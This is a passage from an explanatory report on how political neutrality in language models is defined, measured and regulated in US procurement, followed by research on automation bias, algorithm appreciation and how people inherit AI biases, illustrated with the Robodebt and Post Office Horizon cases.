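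The eight techniques on the list can't all approximate one ideal, because uniform and reflective neutrality require opposite behaviour. A developer who wants to know whether a change has made a model more neutral therefore has to choose what to measure.

Fisher and colleagues had to make such choices when they tested models that companies have since replaced. They first decided which technique suited each kind of question. OpenAI's GPT-4o did well on questions about political opinions, presenting several views in 99.3% of its answers. The researchers wanted direct answers to questions about the rights in the United Nations' 1948 declaration, so they counted it against Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it presented several views on 68.8% of them. The decision that questions about human rights should get only one view is a political judgement, even if many people would agree with it about slavery, for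 example. The researchers themselves call their choices subjective.

### Neutrality as balanced approval

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) want a chatbot to be neutral for the same reason a mediator is, to keep the trust of both sides. They define a neutral answer by two conditions. First, no other answer can raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Economists call the set of such answers the Pareto frontier. Second, the neutral answer has the smallest gap between the two sides' approval of any answer on the frontier.

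To test the definition, they chose 20 issues that divide Americans over values, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue they adapted ten Reddit posts, ranging from neutral questions to angry ones. Five models answered every post in their own way. For each post, GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer supporting each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about the trade-offs, bringing the total to 1,600 answers. The 7,434 participants each stated their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

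The table shows average approval across all 20 issues. A score of 0 means everyone strongly disapproved and a score of 1 means everyone strongly approved, so 0.5 is indifference.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4, without special instructions | 0.60 | 0.72 |
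| Grok 4.1, without special instructions | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answer came closest to the definition on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other kind of answer did so on more than three. Each side's score for the balanced answer was only 0.06 lower than for one arguing for that side, which suggests that many partisans would put up with a balanced chatbot.

Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows why the definition needs its first part. Its gap was as small as the balanced answer's, but both sides liked its answers less. The gap was also small partly because liberals liked Grok's answers more on abortion and conservatives liked them more on deportation, and these leans offset each other in the average, much as pooled figures hid the gaps in the pymetrics hiring models.

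Balanced answers were less popular on some issues. When the answer included the other side, conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion and liberals' fell by 14% on cutting police budgets. One participant wrote about publicly funded vouchers for private schools, "There are not two sides of this coin". Someone with that view would consider an answer slanted if it gave the other side a paragraph.

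A more serious objection is that an answer can win approval from both sides and still be false. Suppose that a plain statement that people are warming the climate scores 0.9 with one side and 0.4 with the other, while an answer that calls the matter unsettled scores 0.6 with both. If these were the only two answers, both would be on the frontier, and the definition would pick the false one. Stray and colleagues limited their study to questions of value partly for this reason. They expect people to object to misleading arguments, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they leave this for future research. Until someone tests it, the method depends on first deciding which questions are about values.

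Neutrality also depends on who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest deciding by group size, so that if an answer has room for three positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least a third of the population is entitled to representation. This rule is easy to defend as a way of treating people equally, but it takes no account of how good a position is. In a country where 5% of people opposed slavery, a three-position answer about slavery could have left out their view.

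Critics of formal equality add that treating a strong and a weak group alike can preserve the strong group's advantage. Defenders of equal approval reply that it already gives a small side as much weight as a large one, and that people often disagree about which side has more power. This reply is fair when the weaker side is a minority, but less so when it is a poor or badly organised majority.

### The American government's rules

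On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. *Truth-seeking* requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

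The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the principles into instructions for agencies in its memorandum of 11 December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Its stated aim is to give the government reliable models "free from harmful ideological biases or social agendas". There is a good case for this aim, because officials use these models to summarise reports and communicate with the public, and citizens of every party pay for them.

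Agencies must write the principles into new contracts, and into existing ones where practicable. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, user guidance, and a way to report bad answers. An agency can also ask for the model's standing instructions and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. It can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. National security systems are exempt, though the budget office encourages agencies to apply the rules there too. The memorandum expires after two years unless the office extends it.

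The two principles suit the two climate questions fairly well, since truth-seeking covers the cause of the warming and neutrality covers the tax. But OMB doesn't say where one principle stops and the other starts. The ban on building in judgements covers only intentional ones. It would not seem to prohibit an unintended lean from the training text, or a deliberate slant that users can see. Fisher and colleagues point out that nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intent, so this part of the rule will be hard to enforce.

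Some critics say that the order itself takes a side. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes a passage in which Trump refers to "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), a cause that American conservatives generally oppose. A neutral model should not take a position on whether DEI is a dogma or a matter of fair treatment. In April 2026, the digital rights group EFF and its allies accused the administration of trying to "weaponize" federal purchasing to influence how companies develop AI (EFF, 2026).

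Defenders can answer that one example doesn't narrow a general rule, and that the budget office left the example out of its memorandum. They can also say that the fault named in the order is the more common one. Conservatives have long complained that chatbots lean left, and one critic told Fox News that AI should be "a neutral tool for information, not a weapon". Stray and colleagues' results partly support the complaint, since conservatives liked the unprompted answers of four of the five models less than liberals did.

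Much therefore depends on how the government applies the rule. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, reports that agencies kept using Grok after civil society groups, including her own, warned that it had repeated claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and Holocaust-denial talking points. If agencies act only against slants they dislike, the policy will not be neutral, however general its wording.

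The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has drafted a contract clause to apply the principles. The first version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was meant for all of the agency's AI contracts. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a revised draft in June gave vendors written notice and time to correct a fault before termination, and capped what they might have to pay for removing a rejected system.

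The software industry still objects. *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) argues that engineers can't turn "neutral" and "nonpartisan" into technical measures, and that companies that build on someone else's model can't change it. The draft would also let the government judge models by its own benchmarks, without disclosing the methods unless it acted against the vendor. The trade association instead wants a duty to make "commercially reasonable efforts", with widely accepted tests. The privacy organisation EPIC (2026) and three other groups want the neutrality provision removed, arguing that undefined terms and secret tests would let any administration pressure developers.

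Hickok has the opposite worry, that vendors who test themselves can tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Both concerns are reasonable, and the government could largely address both by publishing its definition of neutrality and its scoring method while keeping the test questions secret.

The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October 2026. Harper reports that compliance is mandatory, but that the guidance consists of templates that each part of the department may adapt to its purchases. The guidance advises staff to define key terms in their contracts, so two offices could define neutrality differently.

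### How companies and newspapers measure slant

The budget office mentions tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics as evidence that agencies may request. One such test, from Anthropic, gives a model matching requests from opposite sides, such as for essays supporting and attacking the same policy, and a language model then grades whether the two answers are equally helpful. OpenAI also uses a language model as the grader, but checks for particular faults, such as stating a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, or refusing without good reason.

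The paired test can miss a model that serves both sides equally badly. It also works poorly when the evidence favours one side, because an honest essay denying that people are warming the climate should be weaker than one affirming it. Stray and colleagues criticise both companies for considering only the American divide between liberals and conservatives and for not asking people what they think of the answers. A grading model may share the slant it is supposed to detect.

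The Washington Post asked six models political questions in 2026 and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results. The next table shows them alongside the scores from Anthropic's test, as reported in Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*, and the approval gaps from Stray and colleagues. Each test used a different version of each company's model.

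| Company | Even-handedness, Anthropic's test | Liberal minus conservative approval | Only left-leaning arguments, Washington Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 0.12 (GPT 5.4) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.06 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.07 (Gemini 3 Flash) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 0.01 (Grok 4.1) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |

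OpenAI's model did worst of these four in all three columns. That agreement is fairly good evidence of a lean, because the tests apply different norms. Of the other three, Google's model did best on Anthropic's test and the newspaper's but had the largest approval gap. A model may take sides when asked for its view and still write equally good essays for both sides on request, so it can score high in both the first and last columns.

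The newspaper's method rewards a model for presenting both sides, whatever the question. Gemini, which did so in 93% of its answers, was the only model to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer new territory. Readers will disagree about whether this shows balance or poor judgement. The Decoder similarly objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

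A model's lean on one issue can also differ from its overall lean. Overall, Grok gave one-sided left-leaning answers more often than one-sided right-leaning ones, but on transgender rights it took an exclusively right-leaning position that matched Musk's. The Decoder infers that somebody deliberately adjusted the model on this topic. That is plausible, but the answers alone can't prove it. Such an adjustment would be the kind of intentional judgement the executive order forbids if users couldn't see it.

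None of these tests measures factual accuracy. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and graded the answers for accuracy and sourcing as well as bias. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, as did almost 52% of Grok's. All four chatbots also routinely relied on foreign state-owned media, so an answer could give both American parties equal space and still take its facts from a foreign government's broadcaster.

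## Why people treat algorithmic output as neutral

A slanted answer or an unfair score does more harm when people think it is neutral. Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward algorithmic decision-making* (2018) reports that 40% of Americans thought programs could make decisions free of human bias. Half of those under 30 thought so, compared with 34% of those aged 50 and over. Roughly half of all respondents expected a risk score for parole to be fair to prisoners, but 61% of Black respondents expected it to be unfair.

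Survey answers depend heavily on the question. When Pew asked Americans in December 2022 to compare AI with human recruiters, 47% expected AI to be better at treating all applicants the same way, and 15% expected it to be worse. Someone could give the sceptical answer in 2018 and the favourable one in 2022 without contradiction, because a program can contain its designers' biases and still apply them to everyone alike. Such uniform treatment would be mechanical objectivity, which Porter thinks appeals most to officials who are not trusted.

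People's opinions about whether a machine is neutral also don't reliably predict their behaviour. People may believe a machine is impartial, prefer its advice to a person's, follow that advice when other evidence shows it is wrong (automation bias), or use the machine to shift blame for a decision. Any of these can happen without the others. A clerk who thinks the software is unfair may still follow it because overruling it means an hour of paperwork.

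### Belief in the machine's impartiality

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, told 230 Americans about a company that hired almost no women as software engineers because the first screening systematically gave women lower ratings. Some participants read that a human resources specialist did the screening, and others that an algorithm did. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how far the screener relied on facts and ignored personal opinion. The algorithm scored 51 and the specialist 25 for the same conduct. Since 51 is barely above the midpoint, participants seem to have thought the algorithm was less partial than a person, but not impartial.

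In four studies reported in *For Me or Against Me?*, people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer when it came from AI than when it came from a person. Fear of human prejudice can also make algorithms more appealing. People are generally averse to algorithms making important moral decisions, including medical ones, but Bigman, Yam and colleagues found in *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* that the prospect of unequal treatment makes people more willing to accept an algorithm.

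Users have trouble noticing a system's bias. In the hiring experiment in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, 54 of the people who worked with a biased algorithm noticed the bias and 76 did not. Participants rated that algorithm as less fair and less objective than an unbiased one, but the experience did not change their opinion of algorithms in general.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that algorithmic output appears objective because a judge or doctor using it sees only the result, not the developers' choices behind it. Some critics call this "bias laundering", a term Raicu's *On Biased Humans and Algorithms* uses for hiding discrimination behind mathematics.

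### Appreciation and aversion

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) tested whether people give more weight to advice when they think a machine produced it. The researchers asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed them an estimate of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Some participants read that the estimate came from an algorithm, while others read that it was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

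The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when they were told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they were told it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would therefore move up nine pounds for the algorithm and six for the people. Logg and colleagues found the same preference when participants predicted which songs would be popular and how attractive one person would find another.

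In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues reported what they called algorithm aversion. People were more forgiving of their own mistakes than of an algorithm's. After seeing an algorithm make mistakes, they became less likely to choose its forecasts, even though it was more accurate on average than they were.

The two results conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in Dietvorst's control groups, who had not seen the algorithm perform, chose it more often than they chose a human forecast. People may start with a favourable view of algorithms and lose it when they see errors. The alternative also matters, as Logg and colleagues found a weaker preference for the algorithm when people had to choose between its estimate and their own, perhaps because people trust themselves too much. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports another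 suggestion, that people welcome algorithms when deciding for others and resist them when deciding for themselves. That could explain why patients prefer a doctor's recommendation, but not why seeing mistakes has an effect.

Preferring the algorithm was not an error in the photograph experiment, because its estimate was almost exactly the person's actual weight of 164 pounds. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than other people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. A preference for algorithmic advice becomes automation bias only when people follow advice they had good reason to reject.

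### Mistakes that outlast the machine

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants looked at squares of dark and light cells, which stood for tissue samples, and decided whether each patient had an invented disease. For half the participants, samples with more dark cells were positive and samples with more light cells were negative. The rule was reversed for the other half. A supposed AI labelled 60 samples. It got 50 right and mislabelled the ten that were 40% dark and 60% light.

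In the second experiment, 100 people saw the AI's labels for 60 samples and then classified 25 more alone, while 99 others had no AI help at any point. In the third experiment, everyone worked both with the AI and alone, some starting with the AI and others starting alone. The table shows the share of the 40/60 samples that each group got wrong.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
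| Experiment 2, AI then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2, always alone | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3, AI then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3, alone then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake when they no longer had its help. They also tended to make the mistake on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule didn't cover. Practising alone first didn't prevent this, as the last group's error rate rose from 7% to 37% when they began using the AI.

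Few participants trusted the AI blindly. In the third experiment, 81% said they had noticed mistakes in its recommendations, and on average participants rejected nearly two thirds of its wrong labels. The participants were not clinicians and no patient was at risk, so the exact rates may not carry over to hospitals. The experiment is still strong evidence that people can follow a machine's wrong label even when they are able to judge the sample correctly themselves, because the unassisted groups classified the same samples correctly more than 90% of the time.

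### Choosing between equal candidates

Hiring rarely offers such a clear rule. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 Americans to choose three of five applicants for a job. Two of the applicants were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which someone picked him, so every remaining trial had two picks from one group and one from the other. The researchers invented the AI's recommendations and based the moderate level of bias on tests of real models.

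The results for high-status jobs, such as computer systems analyst, were as follows.

| Recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Chance that a participant favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| One candidate from each group | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
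| The other group only | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the AI's recommendations almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only slightly. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who rated its recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than without AI.

This is weaker evidence of automation bias than the tissue experiment. When two candidates are equally good, following a recommendation is a reasonable way to break the tie, and nothing on the screen showed that any single recommendation was wrong. The bias was visible only across many choices, when judged by the norm that equally qualified groups should do equally well. A recruiter who sees four shortlists is unlikely to detect it, but in a company with thousands of applicants, the same tie-breaks would decide who gets interviews.

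The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to detect unconscious associations. The paper itself reports this result more cautiously. Task order had a significant effect that differed between high-status and low-status jobs, but no direct comparison between groups was significant, so the 13% is best read as a trend for other researchers to test.

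### From people to machine and back

Recommendations can also return people's own biases to them in a stronger form. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but participants classified 53% of all the groups as sad. A neural network trained on those answers classified 65% of new groups as sad.

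The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. Suppose a program can learn nothing from the pictures and 53% of its training labels are "sad". Labeling 53% of the pictures "sad" at random would match about 50% of the training labels, while labeling all of them "sad" would match 53%. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random labels of this kind, it classified every group as sad. When they used accurate labels with a 3% bias, the network's bias stayed at 3%.

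Another 50 people then judged groups of faces, saw the network's answer to each and could change their own. Before they saw any of the network's answers, they called 49.9% of the groups sad. In the last block of trials, they called 61.4% sad in their initial answers, before seeing the network's. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such change.

Two more groups received a false account of where the answers came from. The next table shows how often participants changed their answer when the other party disagreed.

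| Real source of the answers | Participants told it was AI | Participants told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 33% | 17% |
| People | 32% | 11% |

Whether participants were told they were dealing with an AI or a person made more difference than which it actually was, which supports the idea that people give more weight to a machine's output. But participants still grew more biased over time when the AI was presented as a person, from 50.5% to 55.3%. The network was more consistent than people are, which made its errors easier to learn.

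Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but their experiment tested only one round of it, since they did not train a second network on the newly biased answers. The effect can also be small. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, alongside an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points. Their average error towards the right rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had influenced them equally.

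The pattern also appeared with Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed White men. After seeing such pictures, participants were more likely to pick a White man when asked which of six faces probably belonged to a financial manager. Participants who saw abstract images instead showed no such change.

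### Judges who overrule the score

Professionals at work often defer to algorithms much less than participants in these experiments do. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed their practice at first, then drifted back towards their old habits. Virginia uses a score to identify people convicted of nonviolent offences whom judges might keep out of prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges often departed from its recommendations. For instance, they were lenient with young defendants, whom the score rated as risky because of their age.

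Judges may resist the score because they have long experience, like the forecasters in Logg's study, or because they have seen it fail. They may also resist it because newspapers might blame them for releasing someone who then commits a murder, whatever the score was.

These studies are evidence against the claim that people always obey algorithms, but people who often overrule an algorithm don't necessarily supervise it well. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* that Kentucky judges were more likely to reject a lenient recommendation when the defendant was Black than when a similar defendant was White. Overruling a score can therefore introduce bias as well as correct it.

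### Who gets the blame

An organisation may also gain from using an algorithm because people are less angry when a machine discriminates. In their second study, Bigman and colleagues told 770 people about the company that hired almost no women and asked how much anger, outrage and disgust they felt. The average was 73 out of 100 when a human specialist had marked women down and 61 when an algorithm had. Participants attributed less prejudice to the algorithm, which statistically accounted for the difference. The first 240 participants had shown no clear effect on outrage, so the researchers recruited more. They also found the effect in five further studies, including one with 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population.

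People's outrage depends partly on motive, and they can reasonably think that a program does not dislike women. But rejected applicants lose the same jobs whether a person or a program discriminates. Bigman and colleagues also found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated, although the company chose the algorithm just as it would have chosen a human specialist. They also gave companies less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality.

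*Algorithmic discrimination causes less desire for moral punishment than human discrimination* (Xu, Yu and Peng, 2022) reports similar results from studies in China. But *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people who attributed *more* sexism to an algorithm than to a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on studies with each result, so the conflict is hard to explain as a dispute between rival research groups. People's reactions may depend on details of the story or on what they have recently heard about AI.

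In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants blamed an AI system's developer and user more when the system gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, but they did not blame the system itself more. A company therefore can't count on avoiding blame by attributing a decision to its software.

### Robodebt and the Post Office

Two public scandals show that an institution can treat output as correct without anyone having much faith in computers. Neither involved machine learning.

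From 2015, Australia's welfare agency used a scheme later known as Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office held annual figures, so the system spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lost her job, and then claimed benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. The system would divide her A$26,000 by 26 and flag A$1,000 of unreported income for every fortnight on benefits.

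The agency then expected her to prove it wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Its staff had previously done more of the checking themselves. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that debts based on averaging would not comply with the law. The government conceded this in court in November 2019, and a judge later put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion against some 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel".

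The harm came from shifting the burden of proof onto people poorly placed to meet it, on a scale human investigators could not have reached. Automation bias explains little of this, because the software did the arithmetic it was given and officials had legal advice that the method was wrong.

In Britain, the courts helped shift the burden of proof. From 1999, the Post Office installed Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches. Courts convicted more than 900 of them of offences such as theft and false accounting, about 700 in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself.

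Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, argued that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by wrong data entry. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary.

The legal presumption that computers work correctly saves time in ordinary cases because experts don't have to certify routine records such as phone bills. It worked badly in the prosecutions of sub-postmasters because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence against it. Defendants could deny taking money, but they could not inspect the Post Office's Horizon software. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in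 2021, partly because the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

### What helps people catch errors

The usual safeguard is to have a person review the output. In a survey cited by the University of Washington, 80% of organisations using AI in hiring said they did not reject applicants without human review. The experiments give reasons to doubt that this is enough. Even having reviewers make up their own minds first doesn't seem to help much. Glickman and Sharot's participants did so on every trial and still switched to the AI's answer a third of the times they disagreed with it.

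Explanations might help if they gave reviewers something to check, but they can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Some studies found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice, others found that they increased it, and a recent meta-analysis found no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

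In the same article, Vicente and Matute used their tissue task to test warnings. They split 175 students into three groups and told one that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and the third nothing about its accuracy.

| What participants read | Errors on 40/60 samples with the AI | Errors on 40/60 samples afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
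| 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |

The only significant difference between groups was between the first and last rows, and only in the second half of the AI phase. The figures were better for the "20% wrong" warning than for the equivalent "80% correct" reassurance, but the experiment can't show that the warning works better, or that either message reduces the errors people make alone. In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias did reduce the bias people acquired. In a third, people who received the general warning still made more errors than those who worked without AI.

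Warnings at least seem to have little downside, since participants who read them did as well as the others on samples that the AI labelled correctly. Ignorance wasn't the whole problem, because participants who read nothing about accuracy had followed the AI's mistakes but later estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%.

People cannot tell from an overall error rate which answers to doubt. The AI in this task was always right about five kinds of sample and always wrong about the sixth, so marking the sixth kind as doubtful would be more useful. Displaying a confidence score for each answer could do this, but only if the scores are well calibrated. A biased system may give equally high scores to the answers it gets wrong. In a 2020 experiment, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model but did not make the decisions they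 reached with its help more accurate. Improving accuracy also requires people to have knowledge that the model lacks.

### Rules that rely on human review

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, and to disregard or reverse that output. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and justice. Vicente and Matute object that current laws do not define adequate supervision or specify the skills supervisors need.

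In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the supervising they require. As a result, he argued, the policies make flawed systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors pass responsibility to the official at the end of the process. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm.

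A defender of human review can point out that judges in Kentucky and Virginia felt free to disagree with the algorithm, but Green's proposal requires evidence that reviewers overrule the *right* cases. The proposal also suits the hiring experiment, where no reviewer could have seen the bias in a single shortlist but an employer could have found it by counting thousands of choices. Its drawback is delay, which matters if the existing human process is worse than the algorithm.

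In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) add that little regulation protects the reviewers themselves. If a recruiter follows the software's choices without noticing, she has lost some control over her decisions but may still be held responsible for them.

### When it is reasonable to defer

Deferring to a machine makes sense when it is more accurate than the person on similar cases and has all the relevant information the person has. For example, someone guessing weights from photographs should defer to a good average. Glickman and Sharot note that it can be perfectly rational for people to learn from an AI they believe to be superior, even if they pick up its bias.

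The tissue task fails this test because the AI judged 83% of the samples correctly, while unassisted participants in the second experiment judged nearly 99% correctly. Someone who could manage only 70% would have had good reason to defer to the AI. Before telling staff to trust a system, an employer therefore needs to know how accurate they are without it on each kind of case, which many organisations have never measured.

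A system's accuracy is also a reason to defer to it only about what it predicts. If an accurate system estimates a prisoner's risk of rearrest at 30%, a judge may have good reason to accept that estimate even if she would have guessed 60%, but it gives her no reason to accept someone else's threshold for parole.

Susienka thinks people should not hand over some decisions even to a system that always agrees with human experts. Someone facing life in prison, or refusal of a life-saving treatment, is owed a decision by a person who understands the stakes and takes responsibility for the decision. On this view, leaving it to a machine degrades both the person affected and the judge or doctor who gives up the duty to decide.

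Understanding and accuracy may conflict. A prisoner who serves an extra year because a conscientious judge misjudged his risk may not feel that she has respected his dignity. The judge could avoid most of this conflict by using an accurate score as evidence and making the decision herself, provided she knows the case well enough to give reasons for disagreeing with the score. She probably wouldn't know it that well if she had only two minutes for each file.
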